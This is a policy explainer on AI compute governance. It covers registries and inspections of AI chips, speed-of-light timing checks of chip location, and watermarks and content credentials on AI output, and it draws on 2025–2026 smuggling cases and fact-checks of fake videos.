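# Registering AI Chips and Watermarking AI Output: Feasibility, Effectiveness and Civil-Liberty Costs

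## What are the proposals, and what problem are they meant to solve?

The proposals discussed here would govern either the hardware behind artificial intelligence or its output. For hardware, governments would register the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, check where those chips are after they are sold, and make companies that rent out computing power identify their large customers. For output, developers would build machine-readable marks into the text, images, audio and video that their systems produce, so that software could later recognise the material as AI-made. Some of this is already law. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and the European Union has required marks on AI output since August 2026.

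Both kinds of proposal respond to the difficulty of tracking AI models and the pictures or essays they produce. All of these are files, which people can copy almost effortlessly and pass on without leaving much trace. Hardware rules therefore apply to chips, which are physical, scarce and essential to developers. Marking rules are meant to make the file itself recognisable wherever it ends up.

### Two cases from November 2026

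On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai held a server system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, matched the numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It requires customers to promise in writing that they will not divert servers, but TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that such a promise does not let the seller track a server after it ships, and that serial numbers often help only after a server has been diverted. Up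 to a year passed between the sale and its public discovery by journalists. A chip registry with location checks is meant to shorten that interval.

Customs officers catch some shipments on their own. In October 2026, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported on servers that the senders had declared as electric components.

The content case began on 25 November, when a TikTok account posted a video of floodwater in downtown San Francisco with the notice "contains AI-generated media". Five days later, an account on X posted the video with the caption "Downtown San Francisco this is just the beginning". In its *Fact Check* (2026), Lead Stories found no news reports of such a flood, traced the clip back to TikTok, and ran it through a commercial detector, Hive Moderation, which put the likelihood of AI generation at 99.6%. Such detectors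 make a statistical guess from the look of the footage. Marking rules aim to give software more reliable evidence, in the form of a signal that the generating tool deliberately added.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for drawing images and which researchers began using to train AI around 2010 to 2012. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Since gaming computers also contain GPUs, any rule must specify which chips it covers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed proposal for monitoring chips, decides this partly by how fast chips can exchange data with each other. Data-centre chips have links fast enough for thousands of them to work on one job. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX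 4090 has slower links, and Shavit excludes it.

Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions. One training run takes vastly more computation than one answer, but models produce so many answers that inference uses most AI hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. They also guess that running a single copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Somebody could therefore run one copy of a stolen or openly published model in a small room, without the industrial-scale facilities needed to train a frontier model.

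The unit for this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with decimal points. FLOP counts a total, and FLOP/s measures a speed. The two connect simply:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at 40% of that speed, would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

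### Why compute attracts regulators

In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue for governing compute mainly because governments feasibly can. The case also depends on compute being important to what AI can do. They put the growth in compute used to train leading systems at a factor of 350 million over 13 years, and credit that growth with the major advances of the period.

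Sastry and colleagues rest that claim on four properties. Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs a large building and a grid connection, and draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since an official can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few firms make advanced AI chips. When the paper appeared, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs.

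The same paper lists reasons for caution. An operator can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Even when the building is in plain view, an observer cannot tell from it whether the computers inside are training a model or doing something unrelated to AI. FLOP is also only a proxy for danger, because some narrow models, in biology for instance, may be hazardous at low compute, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Shavit adds that by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips, many without the security features that monitoring would need. The supply chain also may not stay so concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the more ambitious on-chip controls and another four years for the new chips to spread,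 which is about as long as Ansari expects the concentration to last.

Regulating compute is therefore a good way to oversee the creation of the largest models, but it gives little control over what happens to a model afterwards. Advocates concede this. Shavit writes that people could copy a finished model undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs, and that preventing every misuse at the hardware level would mean policing citizens' personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

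### Attestation, marks and labels

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity or state. The manufacturer seals a secret key inside the chip. A checking computer sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer tests the signature against a public key the manufacturer has released. Nobody without the secret key can forge the reply, and an old reply cannot be reused because the number is new each time. The same technique can prove which firmware (low-level control software) the chip is running. It does not show who is using the chip or, on its own, where the chip is.

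On the content side, a watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as a slight statistical bias in word choice or pixel changes too small for people to notice. A content credential is a signed record attached to the file, in a format set by the C2PA industry standard. It lists details such as the tool that made an image and any later edits. Watermarks and content credentials are both marks, which software reads. A label is a notice that people can see or hear.

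For a mark to inform the public, somebody has to look for it and display the result, and that usually means the platform. On 27 November 2026 an account on X posted a fake video of Prince Harry hitting Meghan, with a caption suggesting it might be real. Another *Fact Check* by Lead Stories (2026) ran the video through Google's SynthID detector, which found an invisible watermark in the first half and returned the result "made or edited with OpenAI". The watermark was still detectable after the video was posted to X, but viewers could not see it without running the tool. The San Francisco video had a label on TikTok, but people who came across the clip on X would not see it. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge says developers will need to work with platforms to make their marks visible, according to press coverage summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

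### Five aims

Public argument often runs together purposes that call for different measures.

| Aim | What someone needs to find out | Measure meant for it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing export controls | Whether a chip has left its authorised place or owner | Chip registry, location verification |
| Seeing large training runs | Who is training a very large model | Reports by developers and cloud providers, know-your-customer (KYC) checks |
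| Verifying treaties | Whether another state keeps to agreed limits on training | Attested logs on chips, inspections, a full count of chips |
| Exposing deception | Whether AI made or changed a piece of content | Watermarks and content credentials, displayed as labels |
| Tracing wrongdoers | Which person used AI to do harm | Customer and account records, with a mark as a first clue |

Export enforcement is the most pressing of these in 2026. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says chips are indisputably being diverted, but the volume is unknown. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that location verification would produce leads and raise smugglers'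 costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who has access to it, and what that person does with it. A server can be at its licensed location while a barred customer rents it over the internet. Gigabyte evidently had this in mind when it told buyers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities.

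A registry of chip owners would not reveal who is training large models, because most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Regulators would have to ask those companies about their customers. Checking compliance with a treaty would be harder still, because the party under inspection may be a government with skilled hackers and a motive to cheat. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that the ones most needed for treaties are the least mature. The American, European and British schemes that Ansari reviews all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

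Exposing deception is also easily confused with tracing wrongdoers. Anthropic's watermark for text from its Claude models, as Uuk describes it, indicates how likely it is that Claude helped to write a passage. A reader could use it to question a suspicious essay, but it contains no identifying information and cannot be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if investigators can attribute an output to a particular model, they could go to the company whose chips run it, have the system shut down and find out who deployed it. This would use both families of measures together. A developer could also design a watermark that encodes the user's account, which would make tracing far easier and anonymous use of the tool far harder.

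### Where the ideas came from

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Shavit's March 2023 paper had a different purpose, to verify compliance with rules on training. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run so that inspectors could check whether it led to those snapshots. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Shavit modeled the system on nuclear inspection, which lets countries run centrifuges for energy while inspectors watch for weapons production. Shavit suggested that if Washington and Beijing could agree on permitted uses and verify them, the United States might be able to lift some of its chip restrictions.

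In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a wider range of policies, including an international registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. The 19 authors did not agree on which policies were desirable. By September 2026, when CSET published its assessment, location verification had become a leading proposal for catching smugglers. Shavit had proposed chip monitoring partly as a way to loosen export controls, but its political appeal is now strongest as a way to enforce them.

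In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways, such as watermarking, for users to know when audio or visual content was AI-generated. Efforts to mark AI output remained largely voluntary until 2 August 2026, when EU marking requirements took effect for text as well as for images, audio and video. Anthropic then announced that future Claude models would watermark their text, and other developers that signed the same EU code of practice are to do so too.

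Critics often call both kinds of proposal surveillance. In its neutral sense, the word means systematically collecting records about who holds, uses or makes something, and the measures differ widely in how much they collect. A watermark like Claude's adds no record of a person. A chip registry records owners, mostly companies, and KYC checks record customers and sometimes the purpose of their work. Governments already keep comparable records. Sastry and colleagues mention the US rule that businesses report cash payments above $10,000. But before anyone sets up a registry, they want to know how a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse it and whether small users could be exempt.

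## How would a registry of AI chips work?

Gigabyte's records of the Shanghai server ended with the first buyer. A chip registry would record every later owner too and give that information to a regulator, who could then check the chips in person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, cannot track chips this way with its current records. IAPS points out that licence applications and export filings show the total a customer has received over time, but not what is in its building now.

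### One chip, from factory to scrap

The manufacturer has to give each chip a permanent identity during production, because every later check depends on it. Many data-centre chips already have a serial number burned into them, and Shavit notes that an inspector can read it both physically and through software. A printed label is much weaker evidence, since anyone can peel it off. The sealed key used for attestation is harder to fake than a serial number, but someone has to power up the chip to test it.

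Shavit proposes to start counting chips before they are finished. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or better, so governments could monitor the production lines with cameras, much as they oversee nuclear fuel plants. The wafers then go to other firms for cutting and packaging, which is a less concentrated industry. Whoever held a wafer or unpackaged chip when it disappeared would be responsible for the loss. Without this early count, a packaging firm could report good chips as defective and sell them unregistered.

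A finished GPU may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. IAPS describes a few large distributors supplying a scattered network of small resellers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield would make the latest registered holder responsible if a chip is diverted. Each company would then have a reason to vet its buyer and file the transfer promptly, because it would remain responsible until it filed. The rule is weak when the last registered holder has nothing to lose, as with a shell company. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) cites US officials who said that Russian and Chinese military buyers could set up such a company within days.

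Once the chip is installed, the owner reports the address. Repairs are where the file would most easily drift from the facts, because data centres keep swapping out failed parts and a server may come back with different GPUs inside. At the end of its life the chip needs a final entry, and owners have an obvious motive to report a chip as scrapped when they have sold it. Taken together, the proposals imply a record like this:

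| Event | What the record gains | Who files it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Unique identifier, chip type, factory | Chip maker |
| Sale or resale | Seller, buyer, date, destination | Seller |
| Installation | Address, quantity, how the chips connect | Owner or data-centre operator |
| Repair | Identifiers of removed and replacement chips | Owner or repair firm |
| Loss or destruction | Report of loss, or proof of destruction | Owner, with an inspector's certificate in the strictest versions |

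Who could read the registry depends on who runs it. Under a US scheme, the readers would be BIS and perhaps the private auditors that IAPS wants BIS to accredit. Similarly, BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can already see US export filings, but the public cannot. A treaty would require much wider access. Shavit imagines an international consortium keeping a directory that every participating government trusts, and such a directory would show rival states where a country keeps its computing power.

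### From a list of owners to a treaty

In Shavit's 2023 design, inspectors read the training logs on a random selection of a company's chips. To choose at random, they need a directory of the chips the company has. The inspector asks for the chip with a particular serial number, confirms that the owner still has it, reads the log and looks for signs of tampering. The inspector can visit, or the owner can send the server to a neutral site, which may suit companies that do not want foreign officials in their buildings.

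A few months later, Schneider, Fist and Heim proposed a simpler version for export enforcement. Sellers would register each controlled chip with BIS and report second-hand sales, losses and destruction, and officials would randomly check that registered owners still had their chips. This version needs no logs or new firmware. Belfield thinks a minimal registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

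*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) extends the idea to the factories. It proposes that chip makers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, and suggests recording serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. This would stop an official from secretly changing old records, but a reseller could still enter false information about where a chip went as easily as in an ordinary database.

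The most demanding version is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk and wants governments to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility under international monitoring. Owners could keep their property and use it remotely, but inspectors might require them to move small clusters into bigger data centres.

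Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would submit a register of these clusters, listing their location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the links between chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

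The threshold of 16 H100s comes from the treaty's limits on training. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the point at which monitoring would begin, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the point at which training would become illegal. An unregistered cluster just under the threshold would therefore be too slow to be worth hiding. The drafters also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. But the threshold is fixed in computing power, and chips get faster. By Nvidia's published speeds, one B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, so a standard server with eight B200s exceeds the threshold.

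Scher and colleagues admit that such small clusters would be hard to find. They expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. Their threshold is therefore well below the size they are confident inspectors could detect, and the treaty would have to rely on sales records, informers and whistleblowers to find the clusters in between.

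### Phones and uranium

Mobile phones already have a worldwide identity system. Each handset has a 15-digit number, the IMEI, and sends it to the network when it connects, so an operator can refuse service to a phone that its owner has reported stolen. This check takes little extra effort because a phone is of little use without a network. An AI chip can do all its work in a building with no outside connection, so it can run without anyone checking its number. Thieves also reprogram stolen handsets with an IMEI that has not been reported, and a chip identifier that software could rewrite would have the same weakness.

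Nuclear accountancy is a closer model. Plant operators declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold and report movements, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies the figures with inspectors, more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals. Chips would be easier to account for in some respects. An inspector can count them exactly, whereas uranium in a processing plant clings to pipes and has to be measured with some error. Belfield adds that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one company, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But nuclear material leaves traces in dust and soil that inspectors can detect, and a GPU in a crate does not.

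The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and according to IAPS this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A chip registry has the same weakness, since checking it can reveal that a registered chip is missing but not that an unregistered one exists. Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), therefore proposes several layers of verification, mostly borrowed from nuclear practice, to catch very large numbers of hidden or altered chips. Baker considers a reliable chip count helpful for a treaty but not sufficient.

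Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, the approach some researchers prefer. They reason that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and a group of modest buildings is harder to spot than one huge one.

### Checking the record against the racks

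Ansari rates a registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and rates physical inspection as deployable now. IAPS compares the methods in more detail. Its ratings are expert judgements, not measured detection rates.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
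| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its licence, a floor plan and an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the inventory. IAPS advises them to check that the equipment runs and to examine the labels closely. In the Super Micro smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants set out dummy servers with copied labels in place of machines already sent to China. IAPS suggests using serial numbers as a first screen, then turning on a chip and verifying its identity with its sealed key. This is much stronger evidence than a label, but it takes longer, and inspections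 are already slow and expensive.

Video costs less but is easier to fake. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, so that any tampering is recorded, and should hold a certificate proving which device its pictures come from. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. These measures are meant to defeat recorded footage and live deepfakes, but they become less reliable as software gets better at generating video in real time. IAPS would use video to follow up on other checks, not as proof on its own.

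An alternative to a visit is a random return request, in which BIS picks serial numbers from the registry and tells the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country. The method requires a registry, and embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise swapped identifiers. It also proves less than a visit, because a chip that arrives on time was probably in the region that day, but its arrival does not show who had been using it.

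A return scheme would require owners to pull chips out of working machines, which they might object to. IAPS suggests the extra disruption would be small, citing a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre where staff replaced about nine in every 2,000 each year because of faults. A return scheme might add one more per 2,000. This argument fits older servers better than the newest racks. In a 72-chip Blackwell system like the one found in Shanghai, four GPUs share a liquid-cooled tray, so returning one chip could mean taking four out of service.

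### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose that 1% of an owner's registered chips are missing. A chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being where it should be. If inspectors pick 300, the chance that every one of them is there is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. So the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The size of the owner hardly matters. If 1% are missing, 300 checks work about as well on 50,000 chips as on five million.

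What regulators worry about, however, is usually a number of chips and not a percentage. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks how many inspections would give 90% confidence of noticing that 10,000 chips had gone, roughly enough for a large AI cluster. Where *S* is the number of chips in the registry, *N* the number missing and *p* the confidence required, the answer is

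inspections = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

With a million registered chips, CNAS's estimate of the exported stock in 2023, this comes to 229, or about 460 a year if BIS repeats the exercise every six months. With ten million chips, the same 10,000 are only 0.1% of the total, so the number rises to about 4,600 a year. CNAS estimates that a programme on that scale would cost just under $12 million a year, mostly for staff; this is a tiny fraction of the chips' value. It thinks a small pilot could cost less than $1 million.

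The calculation assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip is missing. If dummies, borrowed chips or copied serial numbers fool them half the time, the 300 checks have a 78% chance of exposing the 1% gap. If the fakes work nine times out of ten, the chance drops to 26%. Checking fewer chips carefully may therefore be more effective than checking many quickly. The inspectors also have to choose chips from a complete list and keep their choice secret until the last moment.

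Honest mistakes in the registry would cause false alarms. If clerks have entered the wrong location for 1% of chips and nobody has stolen any, a sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of turning up at least one discrepancy. A regulator could not treat each discrepancy as evidence of smuggling, and would have to spend much of its effort tracing clerical errors until the records improved.

Shavit's inspectors would often have to do more, because they are looking for traces of an illegal training run that may have used only some of the owner's chips. For a 90% chance of catching a run the size of PaLM (a Google model from 2022) within 30 days of its end, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to take about 3,000 samples a year from an owner of 100,000 chips. A run 50 times larger would leave traces on far more chips, so they would need only 60 samples a year. Watching ten million chips worldwide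 for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

### Which chips belong on the list?

Gaming cards are the clearest candidates for exemption. Belfield puts state-of-the-art AI chips at less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a registry limited to them would affect few people. Shavit would also exempt the small share of data-centre chips that individuals buy, and Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting the scope to chips or quantities where personal privacy is less at stake. CNAS would exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspection, as long as they remain a small part of the market. That condition matters because a smuggler could split a large purchase into many orders of eight. Scher and colleagues count total computing power instead of separating gaming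 chips from AI chips, so their approach would cover a warehouse full of gaming cards. They would not register every loose chip, and ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody is collecting them.

Chips already sold are a bigger gap, because a registry that starts with new production would miss them and the owners of smuggled ones will not come forward. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025. To find existing chips, they would combine compulsory reporting with manufacturers' past sales records, and pay owners to move their chips to monitored sites. Governments could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. The problem should shrink with time, since AI chips are competitive for only a few years, but an old chip can still run a finished model long after it has become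 too slow to train a leading one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building rule-enforcing security hardware into future chips. Its registry would also include relevant older chips without that hardware, with random visits to check that their owners still had them.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, found in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, and that most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. A registration rule aimed at sellers would therefore need the cooperation of only two or three American companies, but it would miss the TPUs that Google designs, installs and rents out. Registering chips at the factory would cover these TPUs, and they would already be on file if Google later sold them or put them in a customer's building. Chips inside Google's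 own data centres are a low priority for catching smugglers, but leaving them out would badly distort any count of how much computing power exists and who controls it.

The hardest limit to remove is geographic. The United States can require reports from American companies, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. The United States could threaten to cut off firms that refuse, but this would cause a quarrel with allies over American surveillance. A US registry would also not include chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. This matters little for export control, which aims to find American chips that have been diverted, but a treaty on AI training would need to cover those factories. Scher and colleagues propose halting AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, and China would have to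 accept that rule on its own soil.

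## Can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

Inspectors can examine only a sample of chips, and an owner can move a server the day after an inspection. A remote check would let a regulator test every connected chip as often as it wanted. The leading proposal is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a message. Because no message can travel faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is near the computer that sent the message, though a slow response, or none, doesn't show where the chip is.

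### Why GPS and network addresses are not enough

GPS can usually locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), but its signals often cannot get through the metal and electrical interference of a data centre. The signals are also easy to fake, because civilian GPS has no encryption. The report cites one team that built a device that could fake them for about $200, and another that steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

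Safer satellite signals include the encrypted ones that armed forces have and those from Europe's Galileo system that a receiver can authenticate. Data-centre owners would have to install antennas to use them.

A regulator could also look up the chip's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, in a database that matches addresses to places. But anyone with a virtual private network (VPN) can appear under an address in another country. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper on proving where websites are hosted, rejects IP-based location for authentication because it is too easy to fake. Brass and Aarne think such methods might be enough for a closely supervised company that fears getting caught, but not for anyone with a real incentive to cheat.

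A regulator who checks a chip's location by GPS or network address relies on information the chip's holder can change. The holder has much less control over how long a signal takes to cross an ocean.

### Timing the reply

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. That is 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it gives a simple upper limit:

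distance ≤ one-way time × 200,000 km/s

A location check adds this limit to the attestation exchange.

1. A landmark server sends the chip an attestation challenge and starts timing.
2. The chip sends back its signed reply.
3. The landmark stops timing and tests the signature.
4. It halves the round-trip time and multiplies by 200,000 km/s. The chip must be inside a circle of that radius around the landmark.
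5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

The landmark times the exchange with its own clock, so nobody has to trust a clock on the chip. The limit holds even if the outward and return messages take different routes, because each has to cover at least the straight-line distance. The time the chip spends signing only makes the circle larger.

An unsigned implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that the ordinary processor in the same server relay the messages, without access to the GPU's key, because most GPUs cannot handle internet traffic themselves. The owner would have to let the messages through the firewall. The first landmark to make contact would bring in only landmarks near the chip's claimed location. Each would typically take 20 measurements and keep the fastest, which is the most informative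 because congestion can only add time to a reply.

The outline also proposes calibrating the landmarks against each other. Their positions are known, so the delays measured between them show what is normal for a given distance on real networks, which are slower than bare fibre. A limit would then be set so that about 95% of the measured pairs fall within it. This makes the circles smaller and more useful than those from the simple formula, but no longer certain to contain the chip.

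### Tokyo and Shanghai

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with real network timings and an imaginary Japanese buyer. In their first case, the buyer installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way time between data centres in the two cities is 4.665 milliseconds:

0.004665 s × 200,000 km/s = 933 km

The true distance is about 400 kilometres, so the limit of 933 kilometres is loose, but it is tight enough to rule out China, no part of which is that close to Osaka. Part of North Korea is within the limit, but Brass and Aarne consider such a fast reply from there extremely unlikely because the country is so cut off from the internet.

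In the second case, the buyer secretly resells the chip to a company in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds:

0.02424 s × 200,000 km/s = 4,848 km

This circle contains all of Japan and most of China, so the chip could be in Shanghai, or it could be in Tokyo on a very poor connection. Brass and Aarne conclude only that the regulator cannot rule out China and should investigate.

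Replies are often slow for innocent reasons. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of about 7,500. They also found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The formula converts 356 milliseconds to a radius of 35,600 kilometres. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so that measurement can't rule out any location.

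A short delay therefore proves that a chip is near a landmark, but a long delay doesn't establish where it is. Honest owners can use the test to confirm where their chips are, while all other chips remain in question, so the landmarks should be near legitimate customers. None has to be in China.

The Gigabyte server found in Shanghai, whose first buyer was in Malaysia, shows how this could work. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a landmark there could confirm that a chip was outside China if its reply took no more than about 9 milliseconds one way. From Shanghai, 3,750 kilometres away, a reply over fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds. If the server had been connected and set up to answer, it would have failed its first check in China.

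Checking a chip's location is harder near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia. To tell the two cities apart, a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply with a one-way delay of no more than half a millisecond, and an ordinary detour through another city could take that long. Brass and Aarne would place a few landmarks each in North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, and many more in Eastern Europe and in East and Southeast Asia.

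Brass and Aarne also consider a stricter limit based on the speed of light in empty space, about 300,000 km/s, which no communications technology can beat. Many honest owners would fail this version. In the Tokyo case, the radius would grow to 1,400 kilometres, just enough to include Shanghai. After some experiments with real timings, they guess that honest chips could fail more than half the time.

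### What has been tried

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, which already contain the necessary keys, and a possible rollout within six months. Brass and Aarne had already judged in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD could probably add the feature to existing chips through a firmware update. A demonstration on willing owners' machines shows that the chips can run the checks, but it cannot show how many legally held chips would fail in everyday use or how many smuggled ones would pass.

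Nvidia has built a similar feature into Fleet Intelligence, a tool it announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The Decoder, citing Reuters, described the location feature as optional software that times messages between the chips and Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, the software was to come first to Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features than the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

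Nvidia confirmed that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In the same report, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the proposed Chip Security Act, says that Nvidia staff had privately called mandatory tracking feasible. Fleet Intelligence would do little against smugglers, who have no reason to install it, but it weakens the argument that timing checks are beyond current technology.

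The most detailed published measurements come from outside the industry. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, wanted to help GPU renters check that a machine is where the cloud company claims. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time replies from a rented Nvidia B200. Of the 169 devices that got a response, one reported a time too short to be possible from its registered position, so the researchers discarded it. Timings from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

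The estimate depended heavily on the nearest device, whose round trip of 0.79 milliseconds limits the distance to 79 kilometres. For an older V100, the nearest useful device gave a limit of 298 kilometres, and the estimate was correspondingly worse, within 270 kilometres of the declared site. In a cruder test, the researchers timed messages from a rented machine in Sofia to 30 public landmarks. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and they could not rule out Reykjavik as its location.

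Those results are good enough to tell most countries apart, and they agree with older research on locating ordinary servers. The implementation outline cites studies that were accurate to about 100 kilometres with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. None of this work tested the method against a determined smuggler. Alpay and Alpay say their method is not tamper-proof, since whoever holds the machine can switch it off or refuse to run the test.

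Even honest owners would face false alarms. If network trouble made 5% of honest chips fail any single check, checking a million of them would produce 50,000 alerts. Acting only after three failures in a row would cut that to about 125, provided the failures were unrelated. The outline therefore recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip. Repetition does not help when the cause is permanent, such as an internet provider that always routes local traffic through another country. Regulators would have to find the affected sites and add landmarks nearby.

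### Recognising a chip by its quirks

Timing a reply helps locate a chip only if that chip sent the reply. The signature is supposed to prove this, but anyone who obtains the chip's secret key can forge it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. They propose to identify each chip by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, which, unlike a key, cannot be copied as a string of numbers.

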